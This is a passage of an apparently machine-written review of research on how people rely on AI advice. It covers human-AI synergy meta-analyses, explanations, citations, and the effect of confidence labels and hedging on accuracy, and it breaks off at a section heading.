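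Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the later hours of a shift may also have been busier or brought different patients, and the fall over the four weeks may have happened because the novelty wore off. The odds of doctors using the tool were about three times as high when they needed a radiology consultation, so they seem to have kept it for cases where they expected it to be worth the time.

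The finding complicates the idea that tired people rely on machines to save effort. In the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, the AI's prediction was already on the screen, so using it took no effort. In the emergency department, doctors had to stop and open the tool, so ignoring it was easiest. Fatigue might therefore increase reliance on advice that appears automatically and reduce reliance on advice people have to seek out. No one has tested both arrangements in the same department.

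### Which differences from the laboratory are established

The firmest finding is that incentives can change how professionals use advice even when the advice stays the same. The election study and Albright's natural experiment both show this by comparing decisions within a court system. Most laboratory experiments include no similar incentives. Showing people a score also does not guarantee that they will use it. Douglas County's teams had to look at their scores but almost never changed a decision, and the city's bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

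The claim that people defer to *wrong* advice less often at work than in experiments is an inference, because override rates combine good and bad advice, and courts and agencies rarely learn which was which. The Allegheny fault is an exception. Staff there followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but laboratory participants usually do too. The bail judges often rejected advice, which mostly made their decisions worse, so a high override rate is not evidence that people are catching errors.

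How much of the difference comes from the workplace is also uncertain, because none of these studies gave the same people the same tool both at work and in an experiment. The court and child-protection scores predicted events months or years away, often with limited accuracy, while the AI in many medical experiments described an image that the doctor could also see. Judges and caseworkers may override advice more often than radiologists because they face different pressures or because the advice they get is weaker. Blame, fatigue and local knowledge are reasonable explanations for what happened in particular courts and clinics, but only a few of the studies varied any of them while holding the advice constant.

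## Whether a person with AI does better than either alone

The debate over whether people follow AI advice too readily or too rarely matters less if a person with AI outperforms both the person and the AI alone. A doctor's judgement adds something when the doctor and AI together are more accurate than either alone, but it makes decisions less accurate when the two together do worse than the AI alone.

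The comparison can also suggest whether people are rejecting too much right advice or following too much wrong advice. By the accuracy formula, a pair does worse than the AI when rejecting right advice introduces more errors than rejecting wrong advice corrects. If the pair does worse than the person alone, wrong advice must have done more harm than right advice did good. Telling these cases apart requires scores for the person, the AI and the pair, but many experiments never measure the AI alone.

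### The first large answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points.

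The average hides a split. Where the AI was the stronger partner, the pair did worse than the AI (−0.54), and where people were stronger, the pair beat both (0.46). One team of researchers found both patterns using the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

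Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a guess, though it fits the senior radiology residents who recognized wrong cancer estimates. If true, the explanation is discouraging for hospitals and agencies, which often buy a tool because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff.

The kind of task also mattered. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose among fixed options (−0.27), as most of the doctors and judges in this report do. They did better when they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image, but that gain (0.19) could have been chance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

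### A meta-analysis run by machines

Those experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly tested older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI and updates itself as papers come out. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes how AI agents do nearly all the work. The researchers began with 1,759 records from two databases and 12 earlier reviews. Whenever a paper qualifies, an agent collects everything it cites and everything that cites it, which had produced 15,495 records by late October. A GPT-6.1 model read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then looked for the full texts, accepted 420 papers, and extracted each experiment's scores, sample sizes and features.

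| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 (370 results) | +0.53 (1,955 results) |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

The two sets of studies barely overlap, so this is close to an independent replication with newer AI. The gain over people alone is estimated from 451 experiments, but the loss against the better of person or AI alone from only 54. Removing eight outliers shrank that loss to −0.20. Gains over people alone also tended to be bigger in smaller experiments, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

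The coding seems fairly reliable, though the checks were small. The researchers reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves. Claude Fable 5.1, a model from another company, agreed with 90% of the sampled decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts. It also found no wrong figures in 30 papers. Two models can still misread a paper in the same way.

Pairs of a person and an AI gained more over people alone when the AI was the stronger partner, when it explained its answers, and when the participants were not online crowdworkers. Dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results compared with both people alone and the better partner alone. This is only weak support for the proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to divide work between radiologists and AI, because the analysis tested each of these factors separately without correcting for the number of tests,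 and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

The most hopeful result from 2024 did not clearly recur in the new data. Pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. Synergy means the pair does better than either partner alone, so when the person is stronger, the pair has to beat the person to achieve it. There is now less reason to expect synergy from pairing a skilled professional with a weaker tool.

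The results behind both averages also vary widely. By the usual measure of heterogeneity, about 93% of that variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The experiments measured speed, accuracy and creative quality, among other things. A hospital therefore can't treat −0.35 as a forecast for its own tool.

### People who seemed to outscore GPT-4o

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026) reported more encouraging results from 667 people answering multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5% right alone and GPT-4o got 71%, but people chatting with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for GPT-4o.

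Whether this is synergy depends on how GPT-4o was tested. The data come from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which tested the model once when it had to answer with a single letter and once when it could write a normal reply and work through the problem, as it does for users.

| Questions | People alone | GPT-4o, letter only | GPT-4o, normal reply | People with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
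| Elementary maths | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral reasoning | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% |

Weighted by the number of questions, GPT-4o averages 71% when it answers with only a letter and 87% when it replies normally, while people using it average 78%. The 71% in Riedl and Weidmann's comparison therefore appears to be the letter-only score. People using GPT-4o scored about nine points lower than the model did with normal replies, which is how they actually used it. This agrees with both meta-analyses. The pair scored higher only in moral reasoning, and that difference was not statistically significant.

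A narrower claim in the paper is better supported. In one analysis that did use the normal replies, Riedl and Weidmann looked at questions that both the person and the model would probably have got wrong alone. On these questions, pairs did 4.6 points better than they would have by always deferring to the more accurate partner. Conversation sometimes seems to produce an answer that neither partner would have reached alone, but the gain is small and was estimated with a statistical model.

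Rejected advice explains only part of the nine-point shortfall. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36% of them. Much like the participants in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, users had often asked a different question or left out information. This was probably more common because the website stopped them from pasting in the question.

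Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's answer but could not talk to it. In one task, judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people alone were right 87.7% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people with the AI 91.2%, which is synergy. Yet across the experiment's three tasks, the AI got 23 questions wrong, and on every one of them people with the AI did worse than people without it. The pairs still came out ahead because the AI's advice was right much more often than it was wrong. A pair can therefore do better than either member alone even when the person is poor at catching the AI's errors, which is a problem if the person is there to catch them.

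### Quiz teams with AI partners

Competitive quizzes provide better evidence that people can judge advice well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams, each with two AI partners per game. On the questions used to study advice, a team first agreed on its own answer, saw the two AI answers with explanations, and then gave a final answer.

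The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI partner picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better AI answer. Under-reliance was rare, but more common than over-reliance. Teams passed up right advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

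Under-reliance was far worse when one AI partner endorsed a team's wrong answer. Teams then failed to follow the other AI's correct advice 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned right answers more than 10% of the time. Adding a second AI as a check may therefore backfire when it repeats a mistake.

These results show what is possible under good conditions. The players knew the subject, cared about winning, talked to each other and saw how their AI partners performed from round to round. The question writers also aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. The AIs' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so the best AI alone might have come close to the teams' 81.7%.

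Both studies used old models. The quiz partners ran on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several generations behind the GPT-6 models that *AutoAnalysis* uses to read papers. A current model would probably get nearly all the school maths questions right, leaving people little to correct.

### Whether "better than either" is the right standard

Vaccaro and colleagues say that most people who praise human-AI teams have synergy in mind, meaning that the team outperforms both the person and the AI alone. Without synergy, they argue, one could just use the better of the two. But the researchers accept augmentation, where the team only has to outperform the person alone, as the standard when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. For example, if only a judge may pass sentence, a court can't use the AI alone, however well it performs.

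When the law requires a person to decide, the AI's solo score is still useful because it shows how much accuracy is lost by meeting that requirement. In the worked example at the start of this report, the AI alone was right in 85% of cases and the pair in 82.5%, so requiring a person to decide led to 25 fewer correct decisions in every 1,000. A legislature might reasonably accept that loss in return for having someone who can hear an appeal for mercy and be held accountable for the result.

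Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to using synergy as the sole standard even where automation is allowed. An incompetent person and a bad model can achieve it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. An average gain can also hide worse results for one group of people, and the measure does not count the time and training the gain required. Nobody can calculate synergy until the right answers are known, and by then the developer may have changed the model. Ferrario and colleagues would treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of making decisions is reliable, alongside factors such as fairness and accountability.

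These are good reasons to measure more than accuracy, but they don't excuse lower accuracy. An agency that keeps a person in the process for the sake of fairness should be able to show that the person makes decisions fairer. For settings such as radiology and bail, where rare errors do most of the harm, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers could weight each error by the harm it causes, as Guo and colleagues do.

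### Whether better models solve the problem

A more accurate model can reduce total errors even if people stop catching them. If an AI is right 85% of the time and a reviewer catches 40% of its errors, 90 errors remain in every 1,000 cases. If the AI is right 98% of the time, only 20 remain even when the reviewer catches none. But a reviewer who still caught 40% would leave only 12, so the lapse in checking would harm eight people per 1,000.

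It is uncertain whether people become worse at catching errors as errors get rarer. In Riedl and Weidmann's estimates, when the model was wrong, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one 10.0% of the time with GPT-4o and 12.9% with the much less accurate Llama. This counts against the idea that a better model makes people more gullible. But participants answered only nine questions with the chatbot, which is too few for a long run of good advice to make them careless. The estimates also use a 31% error rate for GPT-4o, close to its rate when it answers with only a letter, so some of the advice counted as wrong may have been right when users saw it. In the flight-simulator experiments, students who thought the aid erred more often were less likely to obey it, which supports the idea.

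People can improve on a better model only if they get different cases wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that groups of three people and an AI were about equally accurate on questions about AI safety (62.5% and 65.3%), but that picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored more than ten points higher. People's errors also overlapped less with a model's than two models' errors did with each other. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, meaning that each side tends to do well where the other does badly. The correlation was positive on the safety questions, so people could still have helped there, but this result does not guarantee an improvement.

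As an AI becomes more accurate, a person's knowledge may no longer make up for the mistakes they introduce, even if that knowledge is useful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone only when the AI is accurate enough to help but not accurate enough to replace the person. This range narrows as the person's information overlaps more with the AI's. A radiologist looking at the same image as a very accurate AI may soon stop improving the result. A caseworker who has just learned that a family lost its home has information the AI lacks, and could remain useful for much longer.

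### The study that would decide it

No experiment described here followed professionals through months of real cases while measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. A hospital network could do this with scans. For each scan, one radiologist would decide with the AI's advice and another without it, and the researchers would record the AI's own answer without acting on it. A panel that had seen none of these answers would later determine the correct diagnosis from biopsies and follow-up. The researchers would randomly assign each site an older version of the tool or a more accurate one, without adding errors to either.

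The design needs the radiologists who work without advice. A better tool's remaining errors are likely to be on harder scans, so radiologists using it might catch fewer of them even if they checked just as carefully. Comparing these radiologists with colleagues who read the same scans unaided would separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the scans. The researchers would also need to count how often radiologists rejected correct advice separately from how often they accepted wrong advice, and to report how serious each error was and which patients it affected.

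The study would have to be large, because a tool that is right 98% of the time makes only about 200 errors in 10,000 scans. If radiologists with the better tool missed cancers that their unaided colleagues found, and missed more over time, complacency would be the likely cause. If they caught the tool's errors but overruled it so often when it was right that they did worse than the AI alone, the hospital would do better to let the AI decide some scans.

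## Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

One proposal for helping people tell right advice from wrong is to show them the reasons behind it. A doctor might accept a pneumonia diagnosis that the software based on a shadow in the lung, but reject one it based on the patient's collarbone. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make medical AI's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

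Researchers have tested several kinds of explanation. A feature list shows which facts about a case pushed the prediction up or down. Highlighting marks the words or parts of an image that influenced the prediction most. A written rationale gives reasons for the answer, and a citation points to a source that should support it.

In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. But explanations can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of a good tool's advice, without helping them spot its errors.

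### Early experiments with highlights and heatmaps

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to help, the AI alone had done better than the people using it. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy on their own and 75% with help from an AI that scored 87% by itself. Bansal and colleagues designed their experiment, which Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, with this problem in mind.

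One study used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that simply following its advice would bring little benefit. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the US law-school admission test. All those who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw highlighted phrases or, for the law-school questions, short written rationales.

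Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy with the AI on any of the three tasks: beer reviews, book reviews and law-school questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People with the AI were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with them. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes there.

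Highlighting can mislead people by directing their attention. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that opens positively and ends negatively. If only the opening is highlighted, a reader might stop too soon. Highlighting evidence for both answers seemed to weaken this effect, but it did not raise overall accuracy. Phrases a researcher picked by hand did no better than those the software picked.

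Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice a serious flaw in an AI tool. They gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over.

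Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. With the age-biased model, the heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. The table shows how accuracy changed from a baseline of 73.0%.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
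| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ranges from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2 points. The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave much of the loss in place.

Jabbour explains that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A doctor who sees a coloured collarbone has to work out that the model is responding to age. She then has to diagnose the patient herself, because an 80-year-old may have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason.

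Both experiments tested technology that is now old. Bansal's team wrote the law-school rationales themselves because they found no software that could produce reasonable ones, whereas any current chatbot will write one on request. The results are still a useful warning that people can find an explanation helpful without becoming better at catching errors.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that earlier explanations had failed because they took too much work to check. Someone who receives advice can accept it, check it or do the task alone. Accepting it takes almost no effort but leaves the AI's errors in place. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task, and many explanations don't. For example, to check a meal's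 calorie estimate against a list of ingredients, a person has to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up, which is about as hard as judging the whole meal.

In simplified form, checking is worth the effort when:

cost of checking < chance the AI is wrong × share of errors a check would catch × value of catching one

Suppose a person would spend up to 10 minutes to avoid an error, and a check catches every error. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a check is worth up to two minutes. At an error rate of 2%, a check is worth only 12 seconds, so explanations have to become quicker to check as the AI improves. People also decide whether to check based on the value to themselves, so a check that is well worth the time for a patient may not seem worthwhile to a hurried doctor.

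The researchers tested the argument in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI chose the correct exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line showing the route, and when the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

Seeing the route reduced over-reliance in large mazes (50 squares by 50), which take a long time to solve, but not measurably in small and medium-sized ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, because people had to trace every step themselves. People also followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a small exploratory test, the line showing the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed wrong advice.

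These results are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a response to effort and reward. But every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible flaw, and the blue line made the error almost obvious, whereas a real AI can give a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis. The studies show that people check more when checking is easy, but they don't show that real explanations make checking easy.

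### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on Bansal's experiment, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If an AI gives Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and shows the sentence from a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm it at a glance. But if an AI rates a film review as positive and highlights a line praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer liked the film.

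Fok and Weld support this with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They classified the explanations as allowing verification in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it needs to be tested on new results.

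Feature lists and highlights can lead readers to miss a wrong answer if the AI gives a plausible reason for it, or to reject a right answer if they notice that the reason is bad. On this view, it matters little whether an explanation describes how the AI really reached its answer, because a rationale made up afterwards is still useful if the reader can check each step.

Some answers are also easier to verify when they are yes than when they are no. A drawn route can prove that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A caseworker can confirm that a family qualifies for a benefit by reading the rule the tool cites, but to confirm that the family qualifies for nothing, she would have to check every rule. And if a tool overlooks a problem, there is no advice to explain, so explanations offer little protection against omission errors.

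Nobody can fully verify a prediction about the future in advance. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, and no explanation can show which one will reoffend.

### Rationales written by an LLM

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of an LLM's explanation affects how accurately doctors diagnose. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a short answer with little or no reasoning, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

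| GPT-4's output | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a step-by-step rationale helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The figures support this only when the rationale is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the rationale as with the short answer, so catching errors probably doesn't explain the rationale's 7.2-point advantage over the short answer. GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 points. Radiologists also followed its right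 answers slightly more often with the rationale.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice's quality. When they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the rationale had no significant effect, although this excluded cases where AI support made a larger difference. When they kept all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the rationale still had an advantage.

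The result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list, yet radiologists mostly gave the first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else. But GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, and it didn't get all the same cases wrong each time, so the cases may explain some of the difference between formats. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists.

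### How an explanation can build unearned trust

Explanations may also change how people think about the AI. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. About half saw a list of the features behind the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

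People who saw the explanations found the AI more transparent. Overall, people who found it more transparent made more harmful switches, in which someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer harmful switches, but people who found the AI transparent also tended to see it as more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were linked to more harmful switches.

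This is a plausible account of why explanations backfire, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers randomised the explanations but measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the task. Someone who had often followed the AI might have called it competent to justify doing so. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people.

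### Whether people open the sources

Citations come closest to what Fok and Weld recommend, provided that people read them. However, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tracked participants' mouse movements and found that they checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Those who checked trusted the answers less, either because checking revealed problems or because sceptical people check more.

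*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports similar behaviour across several chatbots. ChatGPT's users engaged with sources the most, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with chatbots whose references were less accurate.

People seem to value sources more than they use them. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), chatbot users called sources highly important but complained about the effort of checking them. Part of the difficulty is the order in which information appears. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that a web search gives people documents to compare, while a chatbot often gives a finished answer first.

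People who check an AI's sources catch some of its errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher. They checked sources 30 of the 47 times ChatGPT supplied them, far more often than people do unobserved. When they checked a wrong answer, they reached the right one seven times and kept the wrong one four times. One participant accepted an answer about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

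The same researchers then ran a large controlled experiment with a fictitious chatbot. Written explanations made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, while clickable sources made them less likely to. The questions were trivia that most people could not answer without help, and sources should help most with questions like these.

### Which explanations suit which tasks

Explanations are most useful when they show evidence for the answer that a person can check quickly. For a question about benefit rules, the explanation would show the relevant passage from the official rule beside the answer. A link is less useful because the caseworker has to open it and find the passage. For an income calculation, the explanation would list each figure and the document it came from.

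Feature lists and heatmaps are less helpful for judging a single case, because they show what influenced the AI and leave the person to work out the answer. Fok and Weld think these explanations are better suited to developers and auditors looking for faults in a model. They might also reveal a wrong input. If Allegheny County's hotline staff had seen the data behind each risk score, they might have noticed the technical fault sooner. For diagnosis, a step-by-step rationale looks safer than a list of five possibilities, but there is no good evidence that it helps doctors catch more errors than an answer without an explanation.

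None of these studies gave professionals identical advice and varied only the kind of explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues held the advice constant but had participants solve mazes, and when Spitzer and colleagues tested radiologists, GPT-4's diagnoses changed with the format. A better test would give doctors or caseworkers the same answers from a working tool, randomly accompanied by no explanation, a feature list, a rationale, a link or the supporting passage. To test the argument about effort directly, researchers would time how long people took to check each kind of explanation and how long they took to decide the same cases unaided. The errors would have to be the tool's own, so that some wrong answers came with convincing reasons.

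## How stated confidence, wording and the form of an alert change reliance

Someone with hundreds of cases to decide can't check the evidence behind every recommendation, but confidence ratings could help them decide which ones to doubt. Suppose a tool gets 60 of 100 difficult benefit claims right, while a caseworker who worked through the documents would get 75 right. If the tool shows 60% confidence beside each answer, she should work through the claims herself. If it shows 95% instead, she has good reason to accept the answers, and 15 more claimants get a wrong decision than if she had worked through the documents.

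Confidence ratings need to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. A tool that is right 75% of the time could show 75% beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but a caseworker would not know which quarter of the answers to doubt. Researchers measure how well ratings separate right answers from wrong ones as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts most results for LLMs between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time has to discard more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Out of 1,000 cases, staff would then have to decide more than 600 without the tool.

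The confidence that LLMs state in words can be even less informative. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

### What confidence labels do to decisions

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of misleading confidence labels. The study gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on 10 puzzles. The label matched the AI's accuracy on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

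Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the labels fitted (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points when they were misleading (0 to 4). Fregosi and colleagues reported the two kinds of error as odds, which are converted to percentages in the table.

| Stated confidence | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Stayed wrong despite right advice |
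|---|---|---|
| High | 32% | 35% |
| Medium | 7% | 59% |
| Low | 12% | 86% |

High-confidence labels made people more likely to abandon a right answer, but low-confidence labels on right advice had a larger effect, because people mostly ignored that advice. Ignoring it hurt their performance because the puzzles were hard. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of them.

The gain of 20 points is probably a best case. The researchers called the labels "calibrated" when every right answer had high confidence and every wrong one had low confidence, and no real tool separates its answers so cleanly. Every participant also saw the same label on the same puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result. Nobody saw the advice without a label, so the study can't show whether labels are better than none. *Engaging with AI* (2025) comes closer to that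 comparison, because it gave participants AI advice first without any extra aid and then with one. When the aid showed the AI's confidence, they followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Written explanations made little difference in the same experiment, so practice alone is unlikely to account for the improvement.

People interpret confidence ratings differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In an experiment from the same project, 5,151 people each rated one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Signs of high rather than low confidence raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Answers that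 were right were rated higher than wrong ones by the same amount. Both effects are small. Participants only gave ratings, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with the advice.

When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, people lost the most trust in chatbots that had been confidently wrong. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may do better to understate confidence. But in the puzzle experiment, people who saw a low-confidence label rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them.

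### When a chatbot hedges

A chatbot can also express doubt in its prose. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I would say it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The reported rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

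In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on harder questions. They asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right on four of the eight. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") on half of the answers, and another saw impersonal ones ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

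People who saw no hedges in the AI's answers were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% for those who saw first-person hedges. Accuracy with impersonal hedges was 67.9%, not significantly higher than with no hedges. People without the AI did best (74.2%), as one might expect when half of its answers were wrong. The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers within each group.

| Type of hedge | Correct when the AI was right: unhedged, hedged | Correct when the AI was wrong: unhedged, hedged |
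|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2%, 89.2% | 43.6%, 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8%, 83.1% | 32.8%, 48.0% |

First-person hedges seem to have made people warier of the whole system. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, people in the first-person group were correct 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. Participants' comments suggest a reason, as those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while those who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

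Even hedges placed at random could help, because they prompted people to check the answers. When hedges were written in the first person, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Someone who can't look anything up may gain much less from knowing that an answer is doubtful.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that LLMs' internal probabilities held useful information that their explanations did not convey. The 301 participants read LLMs' answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more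 confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones.

The researchers then tested hedged versions of the explanations and selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across these experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. A caseworker who sees a low rating needs a document to read or a supervisor to ask, and enough time to do so.

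### A newer test with numbers and highlights

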